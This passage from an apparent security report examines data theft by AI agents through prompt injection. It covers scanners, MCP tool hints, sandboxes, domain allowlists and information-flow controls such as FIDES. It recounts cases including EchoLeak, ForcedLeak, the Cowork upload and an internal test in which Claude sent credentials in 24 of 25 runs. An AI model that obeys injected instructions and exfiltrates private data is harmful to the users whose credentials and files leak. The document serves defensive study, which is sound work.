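Two tools can bring in untrusted content, two can read private data and three can send information out, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 paths. The theft through the printing supplier's website follows one of these paths, from "fetch web page" to "search mailbox" and back to "fetch web page".

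Four of the twelve paths end with a web fetch. Under the usual consequence tiers, every call on those paths runs automatically, though some products ask the user once for each site. The other eight end with an invitation or a message, so the user would see a prompt before the data left. A sensible score would rank the four automatic paths first. Removing any single tool still leaves at least three of the twelve paths.

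The scanner also looks for destructive flows, which need only a source of untrusted content and a tool that can do permanent damage. If the user's document store keeps no earlier versions, either an email or a web page could lead the agent to destroy the budget with the edit tool. That adds two paths. If the store keeps earlier versions, the edit can be undone and the tool doesn't meet the definition, even though a false figure in the budget could still mislead someone.

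### Where the marks come from

Snyk's Agent Scan connects to each MCP server it finds, retrieves the names and descriptions of the tools, and sends them to Snyk, where AI classifiers label the tools as destructive, sensitive or public. It doesn't store the contents of an agent's tool calls. Agent Scan has to start a server on the user's own computer to connect to it, so checking a suspicious server means running it. The scanner asks for consent before starting each server, and Snyk recommends scanning unfamiliar ones inside a sandbox.

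Snyk's product for companies avoids this problem by comparing local servers with a catalogue of earlier assessments. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* says that the product does not assess the risk of local servers missing from the catalogue or remote servers that need a login the scanner lacks. The product also finds Claude's connectors only when someone uses them through Claude Code, so it would miss an office worker's connectors in the ordinary Claude app.

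The product scores each MCP server it can assess from 0 to 1,000 on several risks and by default raises an issue at 600. The five risks listed for a server's tools are manipulative wording, hidden instructions, untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. The list omits external communication, and the scores apply to one server at a time, so a security team that used only these scores could miss a dangerous combination. Agent Scan itself still lists toxic flows among the threats it looks for.

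A tool's description is only weak evidence of what the tool does. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran the tools in their census before counting them. Another option is to read the server's source code. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) presents MCP-BiFlow, a program that finds where an agent's requests enter a server and traces how data moves through the code from there. A language model helps with ambiguous cases. MCP-BiFlow looks for vulnerabilities in individual servers, but similar tracing could show that a tool described as a search tool also opens web addresses. Users rarely have a remote server's code, though, so they often have to rely on the tool descriptions.

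The marks can also go out of date. Under the July 2026 revision of MCP, a server's list of tools no longer varies between connections, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). A scanner should therefore get the same list as the agent if the server follows the standard, but the list can still change after the scan. Agent Scan warns the user if a tool's description has changed, and Snyk advises companies to repeat the whole analysis whenever they add tools or change an agent's configuration.

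### What MCP's hints leave out

It would be simpler if each server marked its own tools. MCP already lets servers attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool, and its maintainers explain on the Model Context Protocol blog that they set cautious defaults for tools without hints.

| Hint | What it means when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't change anything | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something | True |
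| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

None of the hints covers private data. A tool that reads the user's files and a tool that converts miles to kilometres can both truthfully have `readOnlyHint` set to true and `openWorldHint` set to false. A host that relied on the hints could not distinguish them.

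`openWorldHint` covers both untrusted content and external communication, without showing which one applies. It would be true for a tool that only downloads a public weather report, which brings in text from strangers, and also for a tool that only sends text messages, which could leak private data. Developers may also disagree about what counts as external. The maintainers note that it could mean anything beyond a company's network or anything beyond the user's computer, depending on where the server runs. A developer could reasonably set the hint to either true or false for a mailbox server.

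The hints can even make data theft easier. The office assistant's web fetch changes nothing, so an honest developer would set `readOnlyHint` to true. The maintainers suggest that an application might skip the confirmation dialog for tools with that value. If it does, the agent can send stolen data out through a web fetch without approval, even though the hint is correct and the application uses it as intended.

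Many servers omit the hints, and applications differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. As of March 2026, no MCP application showed the hints in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by hint. The nearest equivalent was the GitHub server's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

In March 2026, the maintainers counted five open proposals that would add the missing information, including one for a `secretHint` and another for an `unsafeOutputHint`. The most relevant is SEP-1913, a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations by developers at GitHub and OpenAI who had run into gaps while using MCP in production. According to a discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, it would let a server label a result as private, sensitive or open-world, give its origin, and flag signs of malicious activity. These labels apply to data while the agent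 runs, so they would help more with checks during a session than with a scan beforehand.

The protocol has not yet adopted this proposal, as far as its published documents show. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* (April 2026) lists it as a draft. The charter sets up an interest group that can recommend changes but not make them, and one of the group's open questions is whether more fixed annotations are worth standardising. The July 2026 revision included two official extensions, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), but they deal with user interfaces and tasks. For now, a developer who wants all three marks has to get them from a scanner or work them out by hand.

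### What if the server's operator lies?

Better hints would still come from the server, and the operator of an untrusted server can lie, for example by labelling a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how an application could use a flag it can't trust when the hints were first proposed. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that applications should ignore all hints from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint, telling applications to distrust annotations by default, and letting each application decide how much weight to give them.

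The maintainers answer that hints can inform a policy but can't enforce it. A company that runs its own MCP servers has good reason to trust their labels. It might use them in a rule that blocks open-world tools once a session has read private data, and the rule could also draw on other evidence in case some labels are wrong. If the company needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox. A tool without a network connection can't contact an attacker's server, however its developer labelled it.

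An application needs to trust the server before it skips a confirmation because of `readOnlyHint`. It can safely add a warning because of `destructiveHint` even if it doesn't trust the server, since a false alarm wastes only a moment of the user's time.

The three marks are less informative when a server is dishonest, because its operator receives whatever the agent passes to its tools. Invariant Labs' tool for adding two numbers obtained a private file this way, without a separate exit. It is safest to assume that every tool from an unknown server is both a source of untrusted content and an exit, whatever its hints.

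The main difficulty is that even truthful hints can omit the information needed to recognise the danger. The GitHub and Jira attacks used genuine servers whose tools did what their developers intended. Truthful hints would have revealed the danger in these attacks only if they also covered private data and distinguished incoming text from outgoing data.

### False alarms and missed exits

A shell tool, which lets an agent run any command on a computer, usually has all three marks by itself. The maintainers describe a demonstration in which researchers combined a hostile calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. They say that a single injected instruction could make an agent with unrestricted shell access leak data, whether the shell came from an MCP server or was built in.

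Almost every programming agent has a shell, so a scanner will flag almost all of them. The warning is correct, but it doesn't help a developer choose between two flagged agents. It also stays the same when the exposure grows. For example, Cursor with a shell has the full combination before anyone connects Jira, but connecting Jira lets strangers reach the agent by emailing the company's support address. A scanner has to report the individual paths, or at least a score, to show the increase.

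A tool's marks depend on its configuration as well as its description. If a developer runs the shell in a sandbox with no network connection and no private files, the shell can lose all three marks while its description stays the same, so a scanner that read only the description would raise a false alarm.

The opposite error is more dangerous. If the office assistant's user lets outsiders open the documents, the edit tool becomes an exit, and the number of paths rises from 12 to 16. If outsiders can also add files, reading a file becomes a source of untrusted content, and the number rises to 24. These two sharing settings double the number of paths without changing the six tools or their descriptions. In a programming project, it is normal for files to contain text written by strangers. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists code comments, files and issue descriptions among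 the places where an agent may encounter malicious instructions.

One of the draft proposals, SEP-1862, addresses part of this problem by letting an application check a particular call with the server before making it. A file tool could then have different annotations for a public folder and a private one. This check would happen while the agent was working, so a scan before the session would still have to rely on worst-case annotations.

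Some exits aren't tools, such as the images in the EchoLeak and Copilot Cowork attacks. A complete list of Copilot's tools wouldn't have included the part of the application that loads images. Snyk counts an agent's reply as a possible exit if the person receiving it is untrusted, but the EchoLeak victim was a trusted employee. The developer therefore also has to list what the application does with the agent's output, such as loading images and previewing links.

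Even when the marks are right, a possible path may not be likely. Tests by Zhao and colleagues showed that the choice of model makes a large difference, but the five steps would produce the same twelve paths whether the agent's model resists nearly every known attack or obeys most of them.

In November 2025, the consultancy Thoughtworks gave the method a suitably modest rating of "Assess". Its *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) called the method an early-stage technique and described its results as potentially unsafe paths "for further investigation". A clean result also deserves some caution, because it depends on the list of tools and exits being complete and accurate.

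### Kirin, a precedent from Android

Security researchers have tried a similar check on phone apps. *On Lightweight Mobile Phone Application Certification* (Enck, Ongtang and McDaniel, 2009) described Kirin, a program that checked an Android app's permissions before installation and rejected dangerous combinations. For example, many ordinary apps needed permission to detect phone calls, record sound or use the internet, but Kirin rejected any app that requested all three, because it could eavesdrop on calls and send out the recordings.

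The researchers tested Kirin on 311 of the most popular apps in Android's official store. It flagged ten for dangerous combinations of permissions, so a user had to consider only about 3% of the apps. Five of the ten had dangerous functions. The other five were false alarms, because their descriptions gave reasonable grounds for the permissions.

Kirin had better information than a scanner of MCP tools has, because Android restricted apps to the permissions they declared, while MCP's hints don't restrict what a tool can do. An Android app without internet permission could not open its own network connection, so a developer who left the permission out to get past Kirin would also have lost the connection.

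The dangerous combinations were also rare among ordinary apps, so Kirin could reject them without making the phone much less useful. Nearly every agent that Adversa AI rated has the lethal trifecta, so an installer that applied Kirin's approach would reject almost every agent people want to install.

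## Which of the three capabilities should be removed, and at what cost?

When a scan finds a dangerous tool set, removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the theft, but the choice determines how much work the agent can still do and which mistakes would undo the protection. The options for the office assistant are roughly as follows.

| Capability removed | How | What the user loses | How it can fail |
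|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | The assistant runs in an empty sandbox or uses a separate account | The assistant can't look up the quote | The sandbox or account gives access to more than the developer realises |
| Untrusted content | The assistant reads only text from known authors | The open web and email from strangers | A known author passes on a stranger's text |
| External communication | Software blocks the network or limits which addresses the assistant can reach | Sending messages, inviting people and perhaps opening live web pages | An outsider can read what arrives at a permitted address |

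### Removing private data

The most thorough method is to run the agent in a sandbox that contains no private data. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes something close to this in Claude's chat app. Code that Claude runs there stays in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, where it can't reach the user's own files. Anthropic acknowledges that this limits what Claude can do as well as the damage it could cause. The chat may still contain private data from other sources, such as memories and connectors.

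As a compromise, a company could give the office assistant a separate mailbox that receives only suppliers' quotes, so that a successful attack would expose prices instead of password-reset links. Willison similarly advises programmers that any credentials a programming agent can see should belong to accounts outside the live product, with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little by stealing them.

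Developers can also keep credentials away from the model. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a guide from the security company Sophos, describes a separate process that holds the password and adds it to the agent's requests. If the agent still writes those requests, an attacker may get it to direct one to the wrong server, with the password attached. To prevent this, the guide proposes fixing the form and destination of each request in advance. The agent then chooses only a tool and its parameters, and can't use a service unless someone has defined a tool for it.

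Hiding a password from an agent doesn't protect the data if the agent's tools can still reach it. An office assistant that never sees the mailbox password can still read the emails through its search tool, and so can anyone who manages to control the assistant.

A restriction on one tool may also leave the same data accessible through another. By default, Google's programming tool Antigravity stops its agent from opening certain files, including those where developers commonly keep credentials. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* demonstrates an attack in which the file-reading tool was blocked from opening such a file, so the agent printed its contents with a terminal command. A sandbox that didn't contain the file would have prevented this.

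Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, narrows access without removing it. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) that can access a folder the user chooses and almost nothing else on the user's machine. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine. This keeps a successful attack away from the rest of the computer, at least until the user adds connectors, but the chosen folder may contain the data the attacker wants.

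### Removing untrusted content

After the Jira attack, Cursor's team advised users to connect only servers that access trusted content. Willison called that "pretty difficult", because attackers have many ways to get their text in front of a model.

Removing the ability to read text from unknown authors would defeat the purpose of some agents. Salesforce's Agentforce, a platform for business agents, can answer questions about sales leads that members of the public submit through a web form. If it read only text from known authors, it couldn't read an enquiry from a new customer.

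A trusted tool can also return a stranger's text. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a project's README containing hostile instructions into the context window. Reviewing the connector establishes who made it, but anyone could have written the text it retrieves. The operator of a remote tool can also change how it behaves after the user has approved it.

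Filtering by author gives no protection when the user supplies the hostile text. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work. One step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. The employee ran the prompt in Claude Code. Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials in 24 of them.

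The instructions came from the model's actual user, so there was little reason for suspicion. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment could have stopped the theft, either by blocking the outgoing request or by keeping the credentials out of reach. Either limit would have restricted one of the other two capabilities.

### Why the exit is usually the one to go

Willison (2026) writes in *OpenAI Help* that external communication is by far the easiest of the three capabilities to restrict without making the system much less useful. Without external communication, the office assistant can still search the mailbox, read files, edit the budget and draft messages for the user to send. It couldn't find the supplier's quote without access to private data, or read the supplier's prices without access to untrusted content.

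Ordinary software, such as a firewall, can also block a route the agent could use to send data out. Willison favours such controls because they don't rely on another AI system, which an attacker might also deceive.

Sometimes one setting is enough to block a route by which data can leave. Supabase, a database service, has an MCP server that can read from and write to a company's database. The security company General Analysis described an attack in which a support ticket contains instructions for Cursor to copy secret tokens from a private table into the ticket, where the attacker can read them. As Willison points out, read-only mode prevents this, because the agent can no longer write to the ticket. Read-only mode doesn't block the routes that Cursor itself provides, such as web requests.

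McKerchar is less confident that removing an agent's ability to send data out has few drawbacks. A strict list of permitted addresses can remove the trifecta entirely, but an agent that has to browse widely or call new services can't work within one. Someone also has to update the list for every new integration, which becomes a burden for a company with many agents. McKerchar reports seeing trial projects fail because the agents were too constrained to be useful.

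The best choice therefore depends on the job. Willison's advice suits an office assistant, which works mainly with its user's own material. For an agent that researches public information, removing access to private data may be less disruptive, because the agent needs the live web but has little use for anyone's mailbox.

### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI has added an optional setting to ChatGPT, called Lockdown Mode, that removes routes by which data can leave. It announced the setting in February 2026 in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The setting was offered first to organisations and, from June, to personal accounts too. The current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists what changes.

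| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored copies of pages only |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | No network access, even if the user would approve it |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, though ChatGPT can still use files the user uploads |
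| Memory, file uploads and sharing of conversations | Unchanged |
| Network access in Codex | Unchanged |

In this mode, ChatGPT browses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker's server receives nothing. The limit on images blocks the kind of route that the EchoLeak attack used to send data out of Microsoft's Copilot.

The drawback is that stored pages may be out of date or missing. An office assistant under this restriction could still compare the printing supplier's quote with a stored copy of the supplier's website, but the copy might show last month's prices. The user would have to open the live page to be sure.

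Lockdown Mode leaves the other two capabilities largely in place. ChatGPT still has its memories and the user's uploaded files, and hostile text can still reach it through a file or a stored page. The user can also turn the mode off for a single chat, which would restore live web access while ChatGPT still has its memories of the user. People who use Codex have to restrict its network access separately.

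Connected apps complicate matters. On personal accounts, the mode blocks live access to outside services, and changes made through apps, where these conflict with its protections. It also makes the personal finance and shopping features unavailable. In workplaces that manage their own accounts, administrators decide which apps and actions remain, and OpenAI gives them a guide to the risks:

- **High risk:** any use of an untrusted app, and changes made through a trusted app if outsiders might see the result.
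- **Medium risk:** reading through a trusted app, searching an index that the administrator manages, and changes that only trusted people can see.

OpenAI's test is better than the usual consequence tiers for assessing the risk of data theft. Under this test, the risk of adding a sentence to a document depends on who can open the document, not on whether anyone can undo the edit.

OpenAI originally said Lockdown Mode was for a small, highly security-conscious group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and that most people didn't need it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new Lockdown Mode lets you disable web access and more* quotes an earlier version of OpenAI's FAQ as saying that prompt injection "is not currently a major risk". The current help page no longer includes that wording and describes prompt injection as a known security risk.

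Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode but argued that if users need it for strong protection, ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attacker. OpenAI has other defences that are always on, including some against leaks through web addresses. But it doesn't promise absolute protection even in Lockdown Mode, because data might still escape through an enabled app, an unforeseen combination of features or a new technique.

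### What Claude's web-fetch rule allows

Claude's web fetch tool takes a milder approach. As mentioned earlier, it can still reach the live web, but Anthropic lets it open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation.

This limits the user much less than Lockdown Mode does. Claude can still read current pages, and it can use web search to find a page the user names without giving its address. It can't guess an address or build one to query a website directly.

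Willison (2025), in *Claude API*, identified weak points in the rule when the tool came out. Developers often paste strangers' text into the message their software sends as the user's, and the tool then accepts any address in that text. It also accepts addresses returned by the developer's own tools. If one of those tools searches a mailbox, an attacker can send an email containing an address for Claude to open. That address can't contain private data, because the attacker wrote it beforehand, but the attacker would at least learn from the request that an agent had read the email.

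A choice between several such addresses reveals more. Ayush Paul showed this with a website that had Claude spell out its user's name one link at a time. *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* (Willison, 2026) reports that the site showed its instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing odd. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Its fix also removed a useful function, since a user may well want Claude to follow a link from a product page to the delivery terms.

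Anthropic's documentation suggests further limits for developers who worry about leaks, including a cap on the number of fetches. If an agent can follow links, the cap limits how much it can reveal through the links it chooses. With five fetches, the first opens the starting page, and each of the other four can convey one letter if every page has 26 links. If every page had 676 links, one for each pair of letters, those four fetches could convey eight letters. A cap therefore protects a long document much better than a short password.

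According to the documentation, developers can also restrict the tool to a list of permitted domains. Willison considers this a much stronger protection, provided that nobody can use the listed domains to receive stolen data, but he notes that such domains are tricky to choose.

### How permitted addresses have leaked data

Several products have had such a list and leaked data anyway, including Salesforce's Agentforce. Its interface could load images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired and was still on the list. Researchers at Noma Security registered it. They then submitted a sales enquiry with hidden instructions, and when an employee asked the agent about it, the agent put customers' email addresses into the URL of an image on the researchers' domain. Noma called the flaw ForcedLeak.

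Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and introduced new protections on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) reports that Salesforce regained control of the expired domain and began checking the agent's output against a list of trusted addresses. Because the fix for the faulty list relies partly on another list, someone will also need to notice when a domain on the new one changes hands.

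Antigravity's browser could open only sites on an approved list, but the default list included a public service where anyone can create an address and read the requests sent to it. In PromptArmor's demonstration, hidden text on a web page got the agent to send credentials and private code to such an address. PromptArmor also found three other ways to get data out without the browser, and correcting the list would not have blocked those.

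Claude Cowork can't function without contacting Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed requests to Anthropic's domain. Anthropic's ownership didn't make the domain safe to allow, because customers can also upload files to their accounts there. In January 2026, two days after Cowork's release, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that hidden text in a document could make the agent upload a user's file to an attacker's account. The hidden text included the attacker's account key, and the upload didn't require the user's approval. PromptArmor's main demonstration used a smaller Claude model, but a similar attack worked on Opus 4.5.

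Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in Claude's chat app. PromptArmor says Anthropic acknowledged that report but had not fixed the problem when it launched Cowork. Anthropic later wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." It had thought of its list of permitted domains as a set of safe destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because an attacker can use every function at a permitted domain.

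Anthropic's fix checks whose account a request uses as well as where it is going. A filter inside Cowork's virtual machine now lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries that session's token, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. The filter has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't tell Cowork's requests apart from those of any other customer.

Microsoft's Copilot had a similar problem in the EchoLeak attack. As Willison explains, its list of approved image sources included a Microsoft-owned Teams address that would forward a request, along with the data in it, to any other server.

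A permitted address is therefore safe only if no outsider can read what arrives there. An honest owner doesn't guarantee this, since the printing supplier in the earlier example was honest, but the intruder who had altered its website could also read its logs. Even an internal address may be unsafe if, for example, it is a Jira ticket and the company's support system copies the ticket's comments to a customer.

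### Do strong models make removal unnecessary?

All these restrictions inconvenience every user to stop attacks that most may never face. Some people at Anthropic argue that a strong model with an automated check is now a better solution, at least for programming. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans. Thariq Shihipar, who works there, said the company should have titled the announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta".

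The evidence included a test by Trajectory Labs, in which no attack on the three Claude models succeeded, and a comparison with human reviewers. Anthropic calculated that auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study of permission prompts. The developers in that study had approved most of the dangerous commands. On these figures, a user who replaced manual approval with auto mode would be much safer and lose no capabilities.

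Willison accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve each action. But it blocks only 89% of dangerous commands, and Willison doubted that any version could stop an attack hidden in ordinary setup instructions. For example, the instructions for a software package might include running a second package before testing the code, and that second package could steal every file it can reach. Programmers follow instructions like these all the time, so the check would be unlikely to block them.

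Rehberger's attack later that month supported these doubts, and The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Anthropic told Rehberger the behaviour was working as designed. Willison responded to auto mode by looking harder for a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This goes further than removing an agent's ability to send data out, perhaps because a programming agent often needs the network to install software.

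Anthropic's account of its containment work says that protection in the model will never be fully effective and can't stand alone. It reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses. Restricting an agent can also save the user some effort. Claude Code's optional sandbox, which blocks network access by default, cut permission prompts by 84% because the agent no longer had to ask about actions that the sandbox made safe.

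A strong model and an automated check may well be enough protection for someone with little worth stealing. A company with customer records has more to lose, and a persistent attacker has more reason to keep trying. A network block has an advantage for that company because it works equally well however many times the attacker tries, as long as it covers every route by which data could leave.

### OpenAI's advice to companies

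OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) tells companies to assume that whatever an agent reads is untrusted, and to restrict both the data the agent can reach and where it can send data, instead of removing one capability. It also recommends short-lived credentials that are valid only for the task at hand, and network controls that stop sensitive data from reaching unapproved destinations.

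The guide explains why controlling one obvious way of sending data out isn't enough. In its example, an agent reads customers' cases and drafts replies. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send one alone, but it has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another permitted route. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

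It also recommends testing tools both individually and in combination. If an update gives a connector a new action or destination, the company should keep it switched off until the responsible person has reviewed it. Automated reviewers like the one in auto mode can flag doubtful cases, but OpenAI says these advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

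OpenAI warns, however, that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards less regulated tools. If a company blocks web access for its office assistant, staff may paste the same documents into a personal AI account that can browse the web. This is a reason to restrict an agent no more than necessary, for instance by blocking it from sending data out only after it has read untrusted text.

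## How can software track what a session has read and restrict it accordingly?

To restrict an agent only after it has read untrusted text, some software has to record what the agent has read. The host can do this because it handles every tool call and result. In the simplest version, the host tracks whether each session has read private data and whether it has read untrusted content. Once a session has read both, the host blocks outgoing calls or asks the user about them.

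### Two marks per session

```
private = no
untrusted = no

before each call:
    if the call can send data out
       and untrusted = yes
       and (private = yes, or the call itself reads private data):
           ask the user, or block the call

after each call:
    if the result may contain private data:       private = yes
    if the result may contain a stranger's text:  untrusted = yes
```

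A mark stays until the session ends, even if the host replaces old text with a summary.

Suppose the user gives the office assistant the address of the printing supplier's price page, and the assistant opens it first. The host sets the untrusted mark, then adds the private mark when the assistant searches the mailbox. Neither call requires the user's approval. When the hidden paragraph leads the assistant to try to open a second page whose address contains a password-reset link, the host stops the call and shows the user that address. Under the usual consequence tiers, the same call ran automatically.

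The order of the calls matters. If the assistant searches the mailbox first, that search sets both marks, because a mailbox contains strangers' emails as well as private ones. The software then prompts the user before the assistant opens the genuine price page.

The condition about a call that itself reads private data covers tools that read and send in one step. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give the example of a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A host that checked only the existing marks would allow the email and set the private mark afterwards. Kravchenko and colleagues also check the agent's replies to its user, because private data could leave that way too. A host would need to do the same to stop a leak like EchoLeak.

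A stricter rule uses only the private mark. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) gives an example in which an agent queries a confidential database, which permanently raises the level of its session. When the agent later tries to upload data to an outside cloud service, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. The rule would also catch honest mistakes, such as attaching the wrong file, but it stops many legitimate messages.

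A filter that only inspects text can't replace the marks. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, prove this by comparing two sessions with identical text. In one, an authorised colleague wrote the document that leads to an action, and in the other an attacker wrote it. A fixed rule that sees only the text must give the same answer both times, so it either allows the attacker's action or blocks the colleague's. The host therefore has to keep a separate record of who wrote the document.

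### Denning's lattice and the Chinese Wall

The idea of labelling data and passing the labels on is about fifty years old. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) gives every piece of information a security class and defines which classes may flow into which. When a program combines two pieces, the result takes the least restrictive class that covers both. For example, a report drawn from medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. Denning showed that, under a few reasonable assumptions, the classes form a lattice, an ordering in which any two classes have one such combined class.

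A session's two marks form a lattice with four classes: neither mark, private only, untrusted only, and both. Each new result raises the session's class or leaves it unchanged. Denning described existing systems that worked similarly, including ADEPT-50, which derived a program's class from all the files it had opened and never lowered it.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), made access depend on what someone had already read. Their example is an analyst at a financial firm that advises competing companies. A new analyst may open any client's files. After opening those of Oil Company A, the analyst can still open a bank's files but not those of Oil Company B. If the analyst had opened Oil Company B's files first, Oil Company A's would be blocked instead. Military access rules of the time couldn't enforce this restriction, because they compared fixed labels on people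 and files and kept no record of earlier choices.

Brewer and Nash also restricted writing to files. Otherwise an analyst allowed to read Oil Company A's files could copy them into the bank's, where a colleague working for Oil Company B might find them. The session rule is most like this part of the policy, since it lets the agent keep reading but restricts where the information can go. A host could also build a wall in the original sense by letting a session read either the web or the user's private files, but not both.

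### Meta's one-way switch

Meta's Rule of Two allows an agent to change during a session which two properties it has. In Meta's example, the agent starts with internet access and no private data, then moves to internal systems after the software disables communication. The agent can't switch back, because the text from the internet is still in its context window.

The office assistant could compare prices this way by opening the supplier's page, losing every means of sending data out, and only then searching the mailbox and editing the budget. The user wouldn't need to approve outgoing calls after that, because the assistant could no longer make any. The hidden paragraph could still cause a false entry in the budget.

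The switch requires the outside work to come first, so it doesn't suit a task where the assistant needs the quote to find the right page, or where the user wants the assistant to email the supplier about the difference.

### Marks only accumulate

The main weakness of session marks is that they are never removed. An assistant that works all morning will soon have read a private file and a stranger's email, and every outgoing call after that needs approval or fails. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that once a session is too tainted for a call, or its data too secret for the recipient, further reading cannot make the call permissible. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt point out that LOMAC, which applied a similar rule to ordinary computer systems, had exposed the same conflict between security and usefulness.

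Researchers have used AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, to measure how much these restrictions reduce an agent's usefulness. The benchmark tests agents in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and the chat program Slack. It has 97 user tasks, such as making a reservation or a payment, and 36 injection tasks, each with a goal that an attacker might have. To test security, researchers pair each user task with the injection tasks from the same setting, hide the attacker's instructions in data the agent will read, and check whether the agent carries them out. They measure usefulness by the share of user tasks the agent completes.

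Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, ran an ordinary GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, then added session-wide labels and blocked any call that broke a rule. Without attacks, the agent's average completion rate across the four settings fell from 84% to 42%. Their rules are stricter than the two marks because they can also block a payment or an account change after the agent has read untrusted text. But the agent had the same basic problem, since one untrusted result could block it for the rest of the task.

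### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which uses a form of information-flow control. It labels each piece of data separately by origin and secrecy, and checks the labels before the data reaches a tool. It also keeps untrusted data out of the main model's context.

Each label has two parts. The trust part is either "trusted" or "untrusted", and anything derived from both kinds of data is untrusted. The secrecy part can be a list of people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. The fields of a single email, such as the subject and the body, can have different labels.

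FIDES checks two rules before a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision.
- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are entitled to read it.

In later tests with the same policies, a call that sends data out had to meet only one of these rules. A user could therefore deliberately send a private document to an outsider, but a stranger's email couldn't make the agent send one.

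When a tool returns data that would taint the session, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner (the model that chooses the tool calls) only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. It can also have a second, isolated model with no tools read the contents. FIDES puts that model's answer in a new variable, which carries the labels of everything the model read. This design builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023.

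With FIDES, the office assistant would search the mailbox for the quote, then fetch the price page, and receive each as a separate variable. The isolated model would extract the two prices, and the edit tool would receive the result. The hidden paragraph would never reach the planner, so it couldn't cause another mailbox search. It could still cause the isolated model to report a wrong price. To prevent that, a developer can also require the contents of the edit to be trusted, but then the assistant couldn't use the website's price.

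The formal guarantee is called explicit secrecy. Suppose the same sequence of tool calls runs on two possible states of the user's data that differ only in what is secret. Explicit secrecy requires the two results to match in everything public. Secret data therefore can't pass directly into a public place, such as an outgoing message. The definition doesn't cover what an observer could learn from which sequence the agent chose.

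On AgentDojo, the ordinary agent without checks carried out 152 injections. FIDES with its checks carried out none, after Costa and colleagues removed cases that the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The ordinary agent with session labels also carried out none, so the advantage of FIDES is that it completes more tasks.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, session labels | FIDES |
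|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the agent with session labels. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the gap was 16 points. FIDES did worse in the travel setting because a tainted session could still use most of the tools there, and GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With o1, its completion rate for travel rose to 68%.

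With the checks switched off, FIDES carried out 21 injections, because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and acting on its contents. The perfect score is also partly due to how the researchers chose the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack came from a mislabeled field, but a developer labeling a real mailbox has no list of the fields that attacks will use.

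### CaMeL

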